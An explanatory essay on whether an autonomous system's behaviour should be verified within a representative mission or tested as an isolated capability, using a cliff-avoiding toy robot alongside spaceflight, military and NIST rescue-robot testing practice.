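# Should an autonomous behaviour be verified within a representative mission?

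## What the question asks and where it comes from

An autonomous system is a robot, vehicle or software agent that decides for itself how to reach a goal someone has given it. Before people rely on one, engineers verify it, meaning they gather evidence that it meets its stated requirements. Much of that evidence comes from tests. Testers disagree about how to test one behaviour, such as avoiding an obstacle, that the system will use as a small part of much longer jobs.

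A toy robot from the verification literature illustrates the disagreement. It is triangular and has three wheels, with motors driving the back two. A telescopic pole at the front holds a single range sensor that points straight down. The robot's world is flat except for some cliffs, such as a stairwell. Its only job is to travel from one waypoint to another by dead reckoning, which means working out its position on an internal map from the distance and direction it has travelled. When the sensor detects a drop, the robot has to stop or turn. Stopping takes some distance, so extending the pole lets the robot detect a cliff earlier and safely drive faster.

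Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a robot's cliff avoidance works. She could send the robot on the kind of trip its owner will want, such as from the lift to the far office past one stairwell, and see whether it arrives. Or she could run it at an edge repeatedly, head-on and at an angle, fast and slow. The trip tests the cliff avoidance together with the map, the battery and the navigation, but it may include only one cliff, approached at one angle. The repeated runs cover many angles but don't show what happens when the robot backs away from an edge, loses track of its position and has to find the waypoint again.

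The choice matters because a typical trip might not expose the robot's blind spot. The robot's sensor sits on its centre line, so if it approaches a cliff nearly parallel to the edge, a wheel can go over before the sensor does.

### The terms, applied to the robot

Material from a 2018 meeting of IEEE, a professional body for engineers, distinguishes four senses of "behaviour" in robotics (IEEE, 2018). One is any action of the robot, whether or not the designer wanted it. Another is a self-contained set of actions for a particular task, such as a robot's "avoid" behaviour. For testing, the useful sense is close to the second of these: what a system does in an environment when it carries out one function. The definition includes the environment because the same cliff-avoidance code produces one behaviour on carpet and another on a polished floor where the wheels slide. A tester must therefore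 choose a floor even when the test involves no mission.

A mission is the whole task someone sends the system to do. For the toy robot, the mission is the trip, which uses cliff avoidance, navigation and speed control together. A representative mission is one testers pick because it resembles the missions the system will carry out in use.

*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) informally describes verification as determining whether a system meets a set of requirements. Validation checks that the system does what its users need. Suppose a requirement reads "the robot shall not fall off straight cliffs that it approaches within 45 degrees of head-on". Running the robot at such cliffs is verification. Finding out that the owner's building has a narrow landing with a drop on both sides, which the requirement doesn't mention, is validation.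 Definitions of validation vary slightly. The *Glossary* that researchers in this field keep online follows the international standards in tying validation to stakeholders' needs, whereas the University of York uses the word only for judging whether the specification itself is correct.

Signe Redfield, a roboticist at the US Naval Research Laboratory, divides the problem differently in *Assuring Autonomy for Defense Systems* (2019), using three questions about a robot and a cup: can it pick up a cup, which cup does it pick up, and should it be picking up a cup at all? She assigns individual behaviours and their integration to the "can it" stage, and the whole system, including its decision logic, to the "does it" stage. In these terms, the engineer with the toy robot is deciding how much of the "does it" question to include in a "can it" test.

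A scenario is a sequence of events and conditions to which testers expose the system. *The Future of Software Quality Assurance* describes it as a chain of successive situations, which lets a tester steer the system into a particular situation and check whether it acts in time. For the toy robot, a scenario might consist of open floor, a cliff straight ahead, a turn, and then a second cliff at 30 degrees.

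Coverage is the share of some defined set that the tests have exercised, so it depends on which set is chosen. A single head-on approach to a cliff might execute every line of the robot's cliff-avoidance code, giving full coverage of the code but very poor coverage of approach angles. Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015) point out in *Situation coverage* that software coverage measures in general can miss circumstances outside the machine for which the programmers wrote no code.

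Two further terms, which are easy to confuse, describe the conditions of use. The operational design domain is the set of conditions for which the designers built the system. Leahy and colleagues take the notion from the car industry, where it includes geography, time of day and features of the road. The toy robot's domain might be dry indoor floors with straight-edged stairs and nothing moving about. The operational profile is a probability distribution over the scenarios that occur in use. If the robot approaches ninety of every hundred cliffs head-on, nine obliquely and one nearly parallel to the edge, all three approaches lie inside the domain, but a tester who draws trips at random from the profile will see the dangerous, nearly parallel one only about once in a hundred cliffs. The robot's failure boundary, the set of conditions at which avoiding the cliff turns into falling off it,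 lies somewhere between head-on and parallel, and it may lie inside the domain.

### Why nobody can test everything

If the engineer could test every condition the robot might meet, she would not have to choose between trips and repeated runs. One approach to a straight cliff, divided coarsely into 36 headings, ten speeds, ten pole lengths and five floor surfaces, gives 18,000 cases. At a minute each, she could finish them in under two weeks of round-the-clock work. But each swerve adds some error to the robot's estimate of its position, so one encounter affects the next. Two cliffs in a row give 324 million cases, which would take about 616 years. The step sizes are made up, but the number of cases would grow in the same way with any others.

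Sparrow, Tate and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a US research centre, call this growth a state-space explosion. In their account, current inputs, the contents of memory, mission contexts and possible courses of action all multiply. They conclude that the usual diagnostic, operational and acceptance tests cannot reach every context in which an autonomous system might have to decide. Some systems also keep modifying their own logic through learning after delivery, so the system in use is no longer quite the one that engineers tested.

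Waiting for statistics from real use does not help much either. Leahy and colleagues give the example requirement that a vehicle have fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. One vehicle would need to drive continuously for about 114 years to log a million hours, and, as they point out, collecting the data would mean keeping an unverified system on the road throughout.

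Ordinary software also has too many inputs to test exhaustively. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of software testing in robotics, adopts a definition of dynamic testing (testing that runs the program) in which testers select a finite set of cases from a usually infinite domain. Testing ordinary software still gives useful results, so the size of the input space can't be the whole problem. An older practice in spaceflight helps to show what else contributes to it.

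Traditional flight software for uncrewed spacecraft has two layers. The first is the on-board software, which holds low-level procedures that are each called by a command from the ground. The second is the sequence, a time-ordered list of these commands. Engineers test every command independently, then test each whole sequence before they send it up and execute it. Testing the whole sequence catches subtle interactions between commands, because a sequence has only one path through it, or at most a few, which engineers can examine in detail.

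Under this practice, nobody had to ask whether the test mission was representative, because the spacecraft carried out the same list of commands that the engineers had tested.

The toy robot receives a goal instead of a list of commands. It chooses its actions based on what it senses along the way and looks for another route when something goes wrong, so its path depends on where the cliffs are and how far its position estimate has drifted. If an engineer knew all of this beforehand, they could compute a safe route once and have the robot repeat it, and the robot would not need autonomy. Tests of individual commands still give some confidence in each command, but they no longer cover the interactions between commands, because there is no single path to test.

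Timing makes this worse. An autonomous system often runs several processes in parallel, and the result can depend on which finishes first, a fault called a race condition. Suppose the robot's navigation issues "drive forward" a few milliseconds before the sensor detects a cliff and triggers a stop command. If the stop command reaches the motors first, the robot then drives over the edge. A tester might repeat the same approach a thousand times without hitting that timing, so engineers need a formal model of the interacting processes as well as tests for this kind of fault.

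### From a carton of milk to a list of challenges

Researchers began to set out these difficulties systematically in April 2014, when the Verification of Autonomous Systems Working Group (2014) first met, at the Naval Research Laboratory. The original purpose was to find out whether some mathematical space could ease the state-space problem, but the participants instead produced a list of open research challenges.

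One of their examples was a robot that goes to the store and brings back a gallon of milk. Getting the milk is the explicit task. Crossing the street is an implicit one, and whether the design specification includes it may depend on the route to the store. Not running people over is also implicit, and it applies throughout every errand. Although the group did not put it that way, the example illustrates the difficulty with representative missions. If the testers happen to use a store on the robot's own side of the street, the robot can complete the errand without crossing a road.

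The group saw the core problem as deciding how much evidence is enough to call something verified. They thought running a few cases would be enough only if someone could prove that those cases cover the range of situations and behaviours that matter. Where testers have to sample, nobody could say how many samples they need. Regulators have thresholds for certifying systems, but the participants judged the foundations of those thresholds to be "murky at best". Nobody knew why the existing processes work, so nobody could extend them to new kinds of machine.

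They also noted, while calling the observation anecdotal, that people who distrust a robot on hearsay and then see it operate safely in a constrained setting can go from being wary of it to wandering around in front of it within minutes. If that is right, a successful demonstration gives people far more confidence than it justifies. The group's list of possible remedies included a layered scheme, like a pilot's training certificates, that would divide the problem by capability, from general knowledge to specific expertise, rather than by system, task or environment.

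The April report has twelve bulleted challenges. Several concern testing, including how to produce test sets that find the boundary cases, but none concerns the choice of missions. The group met again in June 2015 to refine the list, with Verification of Autonomous Systems Working Group (2015) setting aside a session for the purpose. By the time of her 2019 slides Redfield could give the number as 26, which she dates to 2014, and she remarked that researchers were adding challenges faster than they solved them. (The slides in fact have 28 entries. The last two are about deep learning and training data.)

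Four entries bear directly on the engineer's choice. Challenge 12, in Redfield's order, is how to design tests "so that passing them indicates a more general capability". This can be easy with the toy robot. If it avoids a straight cliff head-on and at 45 degrees to either side, the engineer can reasonably infer that it will manage the angles in between, because the geometry of the wheels and the sensor is known. The engineer can infer nothing about angles beyond 45 degrees, except that at some angle the robot will tip over the edge before detecting it.

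Challenge 13 is to select demanding design reference missions, which are specified missions against which engineers design and test a system. Good performance on them should indicate that the whole system is generally capable, not just particular components. For example, a trip on which every cliff is at a right angle to the robot's path would be a poor choice because it gives less information than a trip with cliffs at many angles and other things moving around.

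Challenge 19 is how to generalise from a finite number of samples across several variables at once. The toy robot's 45 degrees came from known geometry, and an engineer who moved the rear wheels further apart would have to recalculate the safe angles. For most robots and tasks, nobody has an equivalent principle for working out which results carry over to which conditions. Challenge 20 concerns emergent behaviours, which appear only when several functions interact. A test that isolates one behaviour usually simplifies or leaves out the others. The toy robot might turn away from every cliff and follow every waypoint correctly, but if a waypoint were on the far side of a stairwell, it might keep turning away and back until its battery was flat.

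All four are about how to choose tests and missions whose results apply more generally, though none explicitly covers whether to verify a behaviour within a representative mission. But an engineer can't choose those tests and missions without deciding what kind of test to start from. Challenges 13 and 20 are reasons to start from the whole mission, whereas the inference about angles was possible only because the example contained just a robot and a straight edge.

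### What was still open ten years later

According to *History of Verification of Autonomous Systems*, the working group's efforts led to a technical committee, which the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society inaugurated in 2019. Leahy, Redfield and colleagues wrote their 2024 paper as a consensus view of the committee's roadmap group. They deliberately leave out validation and do not discuss the choice of test missions, but that choice depends on several of the problems they list as unsolved.

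One difficulty is writing the requirements. People expect a machine to do something "reasonable" in unusual circumstances, but nobody knows how to write that down so that a tester can check it. Another is getting from verified parts to a verified whole. Leahy and colleagues use the rule "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away", which involves perceiving the pedestrian, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. Engineers may well be able to verify any one of these, but combining the results into a claim about the whole system is much harder because each part has its own kind of description and requirement. Leahy and colleagues also see no settled way for a system to recognise that it has left its operating envelope, or for engineers to verify what it should do then. A monitor can detect that a vehicle's brakes have weakened, but it cannot by itself choose between braking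 earlier and stopping altogether.

In a passage on opaque AI components, they warn that any assumptions about the distribution of data "will very likely be wrong". This is their most awkward point for anyone who relies on typical missions, because calling a mission representative makes an assumption of that sort.

The list was not much shorter by 2026. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still describes several problems as open, including modelling open environments, the gap between simulation and reality, and composing systems from very different parts. Redfield, Mullins and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Autonomous Systems*, reported in June that P2817, an IEEE guide to verifying such systems, was "approaching completion" after six years. IEEE says the guide helps users define their own verification process for both components and the whole system. Arab, Ferraro and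 colleagues (2026), in *IEEE guide for verification of autonomous systems*, stress that developers can adapt the process to their needs and resources. This suggests the guide will leave the choice to the engineer with the toy robot, who can find support for three different options.

Some testers would verify the cliff avoidance within a representative mission, arguing that people buy and field the system for its missions, and that the aim of evaluation is what the US Department of Defense (DoD, 2025) calls "trusted mission capability" in its guidebook for test teams. Others would test it as a capability apart from any mission, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology does with rescue robots in its test arenas, because a repeatable result about one skill is useful for every mission that needs it. Alexander and colleagues would have the tester start from the situations the robot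 could get into, including those no mission plan mentions, and make sure the tests cover a wide and varied enough range of them.

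## The case for verifying a behaviour within a representative mission

The people who hold this view most firmly test weapons and spacecraft. OPTEVFOR's *Test Planning Handbook* (2024) requires the US Navy's operational testers to test a system alongside the other systems it will work with, in conditions as close as possible to expected combat. After a major weapon is tested, the Pentagon's director of operational testing must state whether the tests were adequate and whether they confirm that the equipment is "effective and suitable for combat", according to the Defense Acquisition University's guide *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*. A radar that detects every target on a test range can still fall short of that standard if its crew can't act on the information in time.

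Spaceflight engineers have a rule for the same idea, "test like you fly". White and Tilney (2016) set it out in *The Test Like You Fly Process Guide for Space, Launch, and Ground Systems*, written for the Aerospace Corporation, a US non-profit that advises space programmes. They trace the rule to investigations of failed missions. A number of spacecraft had met every requirement on the ground and then failed early in flight because nobody had tested them the way operators would run them. White and Tilney therefore ask separately whether the system meets its defined requirements and whether the system and its operators can accomplish the mission as envisioned. They call verifying the requirements "necessary, but insufficient".

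A purist could object that the second question is about validation, so a mission is the wrong place to verify anything. Some supporters of verifying within a mission partly agree. In *The Test Like You Fly and Test What You Fly Approach*, which describes plans for NASA's Artemis moon missions, Gill, Gurecki and colleagues class mission-like tests of the assembled flight hardware as validation, which does not replace the planned verification. But White and Tilney point out that a system may meet a requirement in isolation and break it during the mission, when the load is heavier or one activity runs into the next. If the requirement "the robot shall not fall off cliffs" covers the robot's trips, an engineer who has checked it only on a test rig hasn't finished verifying it.

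### What the mission adds

A survey robot could spend a week collecting excellent data and never return any of it. The robot would have failed its mission even if each of its behaviours had met its own specification. White and Tilney's definition of a mission-critical failure covers this case because it includes being unable to get correct data to the person who asked for it.

Whether a single behaviour is correct can depend on the mission in the same way. If the toy robot detects a stairwell, stops and waits there for ever, its cliff avoidance has worked but it never makes its delivery. Turning away two metres short of the edge is fine for a robot carrying post, but useless for one sent to inspect the edge for damage.

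An engineer could put all this in the requirements, for example "stop at least ten centimetres from the edge and resume the route within twenty seconds", and then test it without any mission. So the argument shows only that engineers need a mission in mind when they write the requirement. White and Tilney go further because, in their experience, engineers don't manage to write everything down. Specifications usually omit the most basic requirement, that the thing shall work, and many details of how operators will run the mission never reach the formal documents. A mission test can expose an unwritten requirement if it matters on that mission.

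A mission also puts the system into states that a separate test would have to create on purpose. Engineers traditionally vary one thing at a time, which isolates causes but leaves the combined effects of several changes mostly untested. A spacecraft goes through four to eight heating and cooling cycles in a thermal vacuum chamber, but may go through thousands in orbit. Its subsystems all run at once in orbit, but engineers usually test them one after another in the chamber, and in White and Tilney's worst example, a programme ran its test scripts in alphabetical order.

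Duration matters too. In one US Air Force programme, a 72-hour demonstration of a payload aborted at the 68th hour. Engineers traced the problems to defects in the flight software, which had already been through its qualification tests. A 60-hour demonstration would not have revealed these defects, and a longer one might have revealed more. The toy robot has a milder version of this problem. On a test rig, it starts each run at a cliff from a known position with a full battery, but on a trip it reaches its tenth cliff with a weaker battery and the position error accumulated over the first nine swerves.

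The best numbers for this argument come from 50 end-to-end tests on 23 spacecraft, in which operators ran the assembled spacecraft from its ground station, sometimes for weeks. White and Tilney report an average of 3.6 flaws per test that would have cut the primary mission short, though the figures in their table work out closer to 3.5. Engineers ran these tests after they had finished verifying the requirements, so earlier testing had missed all of these flaws.

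That is impressive, but no comparison group of spacecraft got the same extra weeks of ordinary testing, which might also have found flaws. Two NASA probes, MESSENGER and New Horizons, account for nine of the tests and more than a third of the flaws. The evidence also comes from spacecraft that operators commanded from the ground. A test mission for such a spacecraft can closely rehearse the real one, but a robot that chooses its own path may never repeat the trip its testers watched.

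A realistic test does not always require a whole mission, either. Before the space shuttle flight STS-93 in 1999, technicians used pins to plug two damaged oxygen lines in an engine. They did not test-fire the engine afterwards because they considered the repair standard, and in flight a pin came out and damaged the engine's nozzle. According to Gill and colleagues, 19 such pins had come out in ground tests, all but one of them at the first firing. One firing on the ground would have given the engineers a good chance of catching the fault, without a launch or a crew. White and Tilney accept that a realistic test of one part, such as a sensor, may be more practical than a test of the full system and better at finding flaws. The engineer with the toy robot could likewise drive it at a cliff with a half-empty battery and a deliberately wrong position estimate, but she would have to know that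 those were the conditions to copy.

The remaining argument is that the user wants to know whether the robot will do a job. Suppose tests show that it handles 99 of every 100 cliffs. If a morning's work includes 24 cliffs and the results are independent, the robot has about a 79 per cent chance of getting through the morning. The user can't do this calculation without knowing how many cliffs there are, and the independence is doubtful, because one clumsy swerve makes the next approach worse. Running whole mornings measures the result directly. The Department of Defense's *Mission Engineering Guide* describes a similar approach, in which planners judge capabilities and systems by how much they improve mission outcomes. This works better for a navy, which has some idea of what it will send an aircraft to do, than for a manufacturer whose robot could end up in any building.

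### How to write a design reference mission

If verification depends this much on the mission, the mission has to be written down. Skolnick and Wilkins, in *Laying the Foundation for Successful Systems Engineering*, trace this practice back to the 1960s. In 1985 a Department of Defense publication made a mission profile the first of 14 steps for reducing risk in design. The profile had one timeline of the functions the system performs and another of the environments it passes through, including storage and transport. In 2000, Skolnick and Wilkins found such profiles too sparse for detailed engineering. The Navy's newer design reference missions kept a timeline and added a military campaign for context, a description of the threats and the physical environment, and a set of "operational situations".

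An operational situation is one event, or a short series, with fixed details such as where the forces are, how the enemy attacks and what the weather is. It describes the problem and leaves the solution to the designers. Skolnick and Wilkins want a family of situations spread over a large area, because the quirks of one region could lead to what they call a "single-point design" that works well there and poorly elsewhere. They also want at least two families over the life of a programme. Designers explore a broad one while the requirements are still open, and testers use a narrower one afterwards.

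*The Multi-Mission Maritime Aircraft Design Reference Mission* (Lilly and Russell, 2003) describes how a team wrote a design reference mission for the successor to two of the Navy's ageing patrol and reconnaissance aircraft. The team began with the initial requirements and a draft account of how the Navy would use the aircraft. They made a matrix showing which kinds of warfare each requirement affected and which sort of scenario would best exercise it. Then they drafted situations from official planning scenarios, other reference missions and past operations, and revised them until every requirement appeared at least once. The result was 11 operational situations: two major wars, six smaller operations and three peacetime patrols. These contained 41 tactical situations, each with a mission statement, a description and a geometry. The team took its measures of success from the requirements,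 which gave minimum and target values for speed, time on station and the like.

A reference mission for the toy robot can be much shorter. The robot has no enemy, so the threats are anything in its surroundings that could stop it from achieving the goal.

| Part | The toy robot's mission |
|---|---|
| Goal | Travel from the lift to the far office and back 12 times in one morning, without help |
| Environment | A dry, open-plan floor, 60 metres from lift to office, with a straight-edged stairwell across the direct route; carpet, then polished boards around the stairwell |
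| Timeline | Leave the lift at 9:00 with a full battery; start a one-way leg every seven and a half minutes; finish by noon without recharging; correct the position estimate only at the lift |
| Threats | The wheels slip on the boards, so the robot stops late and misjudges how far it has gone; the motors weaken as the battery drains |
| Measures of success | No wheel crosses an edge; at least 22 of the 24 legs end on time and within 30 centimetres of the waypoint |

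This mission tests quite a lot about cliff avoidance. If the robot heads straight for its waypoint, it meets the stairwell up to 24 times on a slippery floor, with the battery running down and varying errors in its position. Each time it has to stop short of the stairwell and also get round it. If the robot tends to keep turning away from the edge and then back towards the waypoint until its battery is flat, this will show up on the first leg.

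The mission leaves out most of the angles at which the robot could approach an edge. Because the route never changes, the robot will probably approach at about the same two angles all morning, one on the way out and one on the way back. Nearly parallel approaches, where a wheel can cross the edge before the sensor does, made up one in a hundred encounters in the invented profile of the robot's use. Even if every encounter were drawn independently from that profile, 24 encounters would include a nearly parallel one only about 21 per cent of the time. The mission also has no curved edges, no narrow landings and no second cliff just after the first.

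The robot might even pass without using its cliff avoidance. If its map shows the stairwell, the navigation may steer around it every time, and the robot would complete all 24 legs with a broken cliff sensor. The engineer therefore has to log whether the sensor ever detected an edge. *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018) lists linking a system's performance to its individual behaviours as one of ten recurring challenges, and compares it to working out which players, and which of their actions, win a team its matches.

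She could improve the mission by moving the waypoints so that the robot approaches the stairwell from many angles. But the mission would then look less like the owner's actual morning, and that resemblance was the reason for choosing it.

### From one hard mission to similar ones

We can sometimes infer from a robot's success on one hard mission that it will succeed on similar ones. For example, when the toy robot's pole has a fixed length, its stopping distance grows with its speed and with the slipperiness of the floor. So if it stops in time at full speed on polished boards, it will stop in time at half speed on carpet, other things being equal.

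Other things may not be equal, because the robot adjusts its own pole. When it drives fast, it extends the pole and detects cliffs early. On a slower, seemingly easier trip, it may retract the pole, and if it retracts it too far, it could drive over an edge. Success on the hard mission therefore implies success on the easier one only if the tester knows which conditions affect the outcome and in which direction, the hard mission is at least as demanding in every one of them, and the system does not switch to a different way of acting between the two. Autonomous systems are unlikely to meet the last requirement, because they are designed to choose different actions in different circumstances.

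Hard missions are also not necessarily typical ones. Skolnick and Wilkins describe their situations as a representative sampling of the problem, yet they design each one to stress some feature of the system. This makes sense if the aim is to represent the range of demands, but it does not show how often each demand arises. For example, two of the patrol aircraft's 11 situations are major wars, although the aircraft is not expected to spend two elevenths of its life in major wars. A pass rate over such missions therefore isn't the success rate that users will see. The test strategy that DAU describes emphasises hard missions, stressing a system at least to the limits of its documented mission profile and in some cases beyond.

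For the patrol aircraft, the Navy decided what counted as hard or typical. Several of its organisations agreed on the 11 operational situations at a meeting on 17 May 2001, and a team from various Navy organisations approved the 41 tactical ones at a two-day review in August. The Navy had plenty of experience to draw on because it had flown the older aircraft since the early 1960s. Even so, Lilly and Russell warn readers not to treat the situations as complete.

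A new kind of robot has no such history, and people may misjudge what it finds difficult. Haugh and colleagues note that specifications of autonomous behaviour are often incomplete because their writers rely on an analogy with human behaviour. A person walking alongside a stairwell is in no more danger than one walking straight towards it, so a sensible panel might well leave the toy robot's most dangerous approach off the list. It also matters who sits on the panel, because a manufacturer that picks its own reference mission has an interest in choosing one its robot can pass.

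### The objection from the Institute for Defense Analyses

Haugh and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses argue that observing a system's overall performance in a limited set of scenarios, even well-chosen ones, will not generally be enough to validate or verify its decision-making, especially if it has to work in a team with people. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) explain part of the difficulty in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*. They divide a machine's decision into perceiving, reasoning and selecting an action, and an observer who sees only the action can't tell which of these went wrong.

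An observer who sees the right action also can't tell whether the decision behind it was sound. Suppose the toy robot turns away from the stairwell because the shiny boards gave a false reading just before the real edge. It passes the test, then drives off the next staircase, which has carpet up to the edge. Both papers call for instruments that record what happens inside the decision software, so engineers can check the reasons for an action as well as its result.

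Sparrow and colleagues also draw a stronger conclusion from the state-space explosion: nobody can test "even a representative sample" of the cases. The number of cases can't be the whole reason, because a pollster can estimate how a country of 300 million will vote from a couple of thousand people, as long as she can draw them at random. Sparrow and colleagues also give a better reason, that the distribution to sample from is likely to be unknown for autonomous systems, even when there is no adversary. This makes it hard to call any mission "representative". The engineer who wrote the toy robot's morning made it up from what she believed about the building, rather than sampling it from a distribution.

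They exempt simple systems, such as anti-lock brakes, whose decisions depend on a few easily understood readings. The toy robot has only one sensor, so it probably qualifies as simple during a single approach to a straight cliff, but not over a whole morning, when each encounter with a cliff affects the next.

Defenders of mission testing can reply that they never claimed to cover every case, only to supply evidence about use. White and Tilney run such tests largely to find flaws, and a flaw that appears at the 68th hour of a realistic demonstration is real whether or not anybody knows the distribution of missions. This reply is much stronger for a failure, which shows that the system can fail in something like normal use, than for a pass, which shows only that the system completed one test.

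The two sides are closer than they first appear, because Sparrow and colleagues rule out verifying decision-making solely with mission results and other outside observations. They propose an assurance argument, a reasoned case for dependability that draws on all the available evidence, which can include mission results. As a precedent, they point out that military services field explosives after analysts estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure at below one in a million, which is too small to measure by testing. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) also has testers break down both the mission and the system, then gather evidence from repeated tests.

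To fit into an assurance argument, a mission test needs a record of what it left out. In the process that Gill and colleagues propose for Artemis, engineers log each gap between the test and the flight as an exception and assess how it could affect the crew and the mission. They then improve the test or document the remaining risk. *"Test Like You Fly" Philosophy Applied to Ground Segment Testing* (White, 2008) includes a table for finding such gaps. The table rates each phase of a flight by what engineers can test as flown. For instance, engineers can reproduce the timeline and starting conditions of a newly released spacecraft's search for the sun, but not the environment.

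For the toy robot, the first exception would be "no approaches nearly parallel to the edge". The engineer can write this down because she knows where the sensor is. With a more complicated robot, the important gap could be a situation nobody thought to put in the table.

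## The case for verifying a behaviour as a capability, apart from any mission

A manufacturer that sells the toy robot to a hospital, a school and a warehouse can't write one representative mission for all three, and some customers will use the robot for jobs nobody has planned. Nearly all of these jobs will involve avoiding cliffs. If engineers establish once which cliffs the robot avoids, and how reliably, they can use the result for every job, whereas if they verify the behaviour only within the hospital's rounds, they will have to start again for the school.

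Testing the behaviour by itself also makes failures easier to explain. When the robot misses three of its 24 legs in a morning, the cause could be the map, the battery, the wheels or the cliff sensor. When it falls off an edge on a test rig, with a full battery and a known position, the engineer has far fewer possible causes to check. Robots are also easier to compare on a rig, because they all approach the same edge at the same angle, whereas two robots in the same building may choose different routes and so encounter different cliffs.

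Short tests are also quick to repeat. If the engineer wants 80 per cent confidence that the robot stops at a head-on cliff at least 99 times in 100, she needs 161 successes in a row, because a robot with a success rate below 99 per cent would manage that streak less than one time in five. At a minute per run, this takes under three hours. Establishing the same success rate for whole mornings, with the same confidence, would take 161 mornings, or more than five months.

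### NIST's test arenas for rescue robots

The best-developed tests of this kind are for response robots, which bomb squads, firefighters and search-and-rescue teams send into places too dangerous for people. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, began developing the tests with the Department of Homeland Security in 2005. According to NIST's *Guide for Evaluating, Purchasing, and Training with Response Robots*, urban search-and-rescue teams supplied over 100 requirements for 13 categories of robot. Responders ranked the requirements, engineers built apparatus to test them, and a committee of the standards body ASTM International voted on the tests that worked. The suite has since grown to more than 50 test methods for robots on land, in the air and in water, according to NIST's *Ground Robot Tests*.

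Each method tests one skill, which ASTM (2022) calls an "elemental capability". The RoboCupRescue Robot League (2023), a competition in which teams build robots for such tests, groups the tests into manoeuvring, mobility, dexterity and exploration. The apparatus represents a real task but leaves out most of its surroundings. For example, ASTM (2020) specifies a terrain of 15-degree ramps, which a robot can cross in a figure of eight. Builders use cheap materials, often a wood-chip board with about the same friction as dusty concrete, so that a laboratory in Germany or Japan can compare its results with those from Maryland.

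A test method consists of an apparatus, a procedure, a metric and a definition of a fault. In one speed test from NIST's *Maneuvering and Mobility Tests* (2021), the apparatus is a 24-metre line on the ground with an obstacle beyond each end. An operator, who can't see the robot directly, drives it along the line, keeping the line between its wheels or tracks, then goes round the obstacle and comes back. The metric is the number of successful laps, which the tester also uses to work out the average speed. A lap doesn't count if the robot strays off the line, or if anybody touches the robot or helps the operator.

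NIST encourages operators to practise the tests beforehand, because the tests should measure what a robot can do at its best. It also changes environmental conditions such as lighting or wetness one at a time. This is the right way to find out why a robot fails on wet stairs, although White and Tilney criticise the practice in spacecraft testing.

Some properties that seem to need a mission, such as endurance, can be tested separately. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Evaluating Ground Response Robot Endurance Using Reproducible Terrains* (2023) has a robot operate continuously on a repeatable terrain. Such a test could reveal a motor that overheats after several hours, but it would be less likely to reveal a fault that appears only when the robot has spent those hours switching between driving, mapping and sending data.

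### How much a pass is worth

A robot passes a NIST test if it completes the first ten repetitions without a failure. If it doesn't, the operator continues to 20 repetitions, where one failure is allowed, and if necessary to 30, where three are allowed. NIST describes this as 80 per cent reliability with 80 per cent confidence, though an organisation that pays for the tests can set other thresholds.

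If the repetitions are independent, a robot with a true success rate of 80 per cent has about a 19.5 per cent chance of passing, and a less reliable robot has a lower chance. A robot with a true success rate of 95 per cent has about a 95 per cent chance of passing.

Published results probably overstate the robots' abilities a little. Developers supply expert operators, may attempt a test as often as they like and can withhold the results of trials that go badly. NIST limits this problem by requiring the full 30 repetitions on any later attempt, but a robot with a true success rate of 80 per cent still has about a 38 per cent chance of passing at least once in three attempts. NIST sensibly advises buyers to count a missing result as a failure if the skill is critical.

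An 80 per cent threshold also suits some skills better than others. A robot that fails to open a door can often try again, but an indoor robot that drives off one staircase in five is useless. The engineer with the toy robot would therefore need a much higher threshold and many more runs.

Buyers have found the results useful. A US military organisation that deals with improvised bombs chose 27 of the test methods to specify a lightweight reconnaissance robot, then initially bought roughly $32 million worth. A working group of 13 bomb squads around Washington chose 29 for robots that remove suspicious packages from buses and trains. The two groups had quite different missions but could draw on the same set of tests. The tests may even outlast the machines they were written for, since Norton (2025), in *Robotics Standards and Performance Measurement*, lists several as applicable to humanoid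 robots. However, a pass may not predict as much about a machine on legs as about one on tracks.

Repeating one task can also improve a design quickly. For the reconnaissance robots, NIST drafted a test in which people throw the robot over a 2.4-metre wall and then check that it can still drive, see and hear. Developers were reluctant to throw their robots at first. Some then redesigned the robots' wheels, and one gave its robot a way to keep its orientation in flight. NIST reports that the robots delivered were clearly more capable and reliable than those it first tested. If a robot had broken halfway through a long reconnaissance mission, its designers would have had fewer chances to learn what happens when it lands.

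Almost all of this evidence comes from robots with a person at the controls, which is its main weakness for autonomous behaviours. A pass on the stairs shows that the robot can climb them with that operator driving. If the operator notices that a track is slipping and backs off, the score includes her judgement. NIST allows autonomous functions and records how much of the time the operator intervenes, but that is only a rough measure of how much the robot does for itself.

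The closest test to cliff avoidance in NIST's 2021 collection is for autonomously avoiding "positive and negative obstacles" (objects that stick up, and holes or drops). It did not yet have an ASTM number. Part of the difficulty may be choosing the apparatus, because the obstacles have to be selected from everything that might be in a robot's way, whereas a stair-climbing test just needs stairs. *Preliminary Development of a Test Method for Obstacle Detection and Avoidance* (2016) describes an attempt to build such a test for industrial robots, which had to start with a taxonomy of obstacles' physical characteristics. If a test uses only some obstacles, anyone reporting the result needs to state which ones it applies to.

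### Contracts: what the behaviour assumes and what it guarantees

Computer scientists write such statements as assume-guarantee contracts, which they developed for modular software and later extended to physical machines. In a doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology, *Formal Methods for Test and Evaluation*, Graebener (2024) uses these contracts to reason about tests of autonomous vehicles.

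A contract is a pair, C = (A, G). A is a set of assumptions about the component's environment, and G is what the component guarantees when those assumptions hold. Think of each as a set of possible runs, so that A contains every run in which the assumptions are true. A component M, treated as the set of runs it can produce, satisfies the contract if

M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A.

In other words, every run either fulfils the guarantee or takes place where the assumptions are false.

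For the toy robot's cliff avoidance, let A be "all cliffs are straight, and the robot meets them within 45 degrees of perpendicular", and let G be "no wheel crosses an edge". If the robot meets a cliff at 30 degrees from perpendicular and falls off, it has broken the contract. Falling off after meeting one at 70 degrees doesn't break the contract, because A did not hold.

A mission may use the behaviour if the mission keeps A true. Suppose the morning round between the lift and the far office brings the robot to one straight stairwell, at 10 degrees from perpendicular on the way out and 20 degrees on the way back. The engineer can rely on the contract there without retesting the cliff avoidance, but she can't rely on it in a school with a curved gallery. She can establish both from floor plans and likely routes before anyone switches the robot on.

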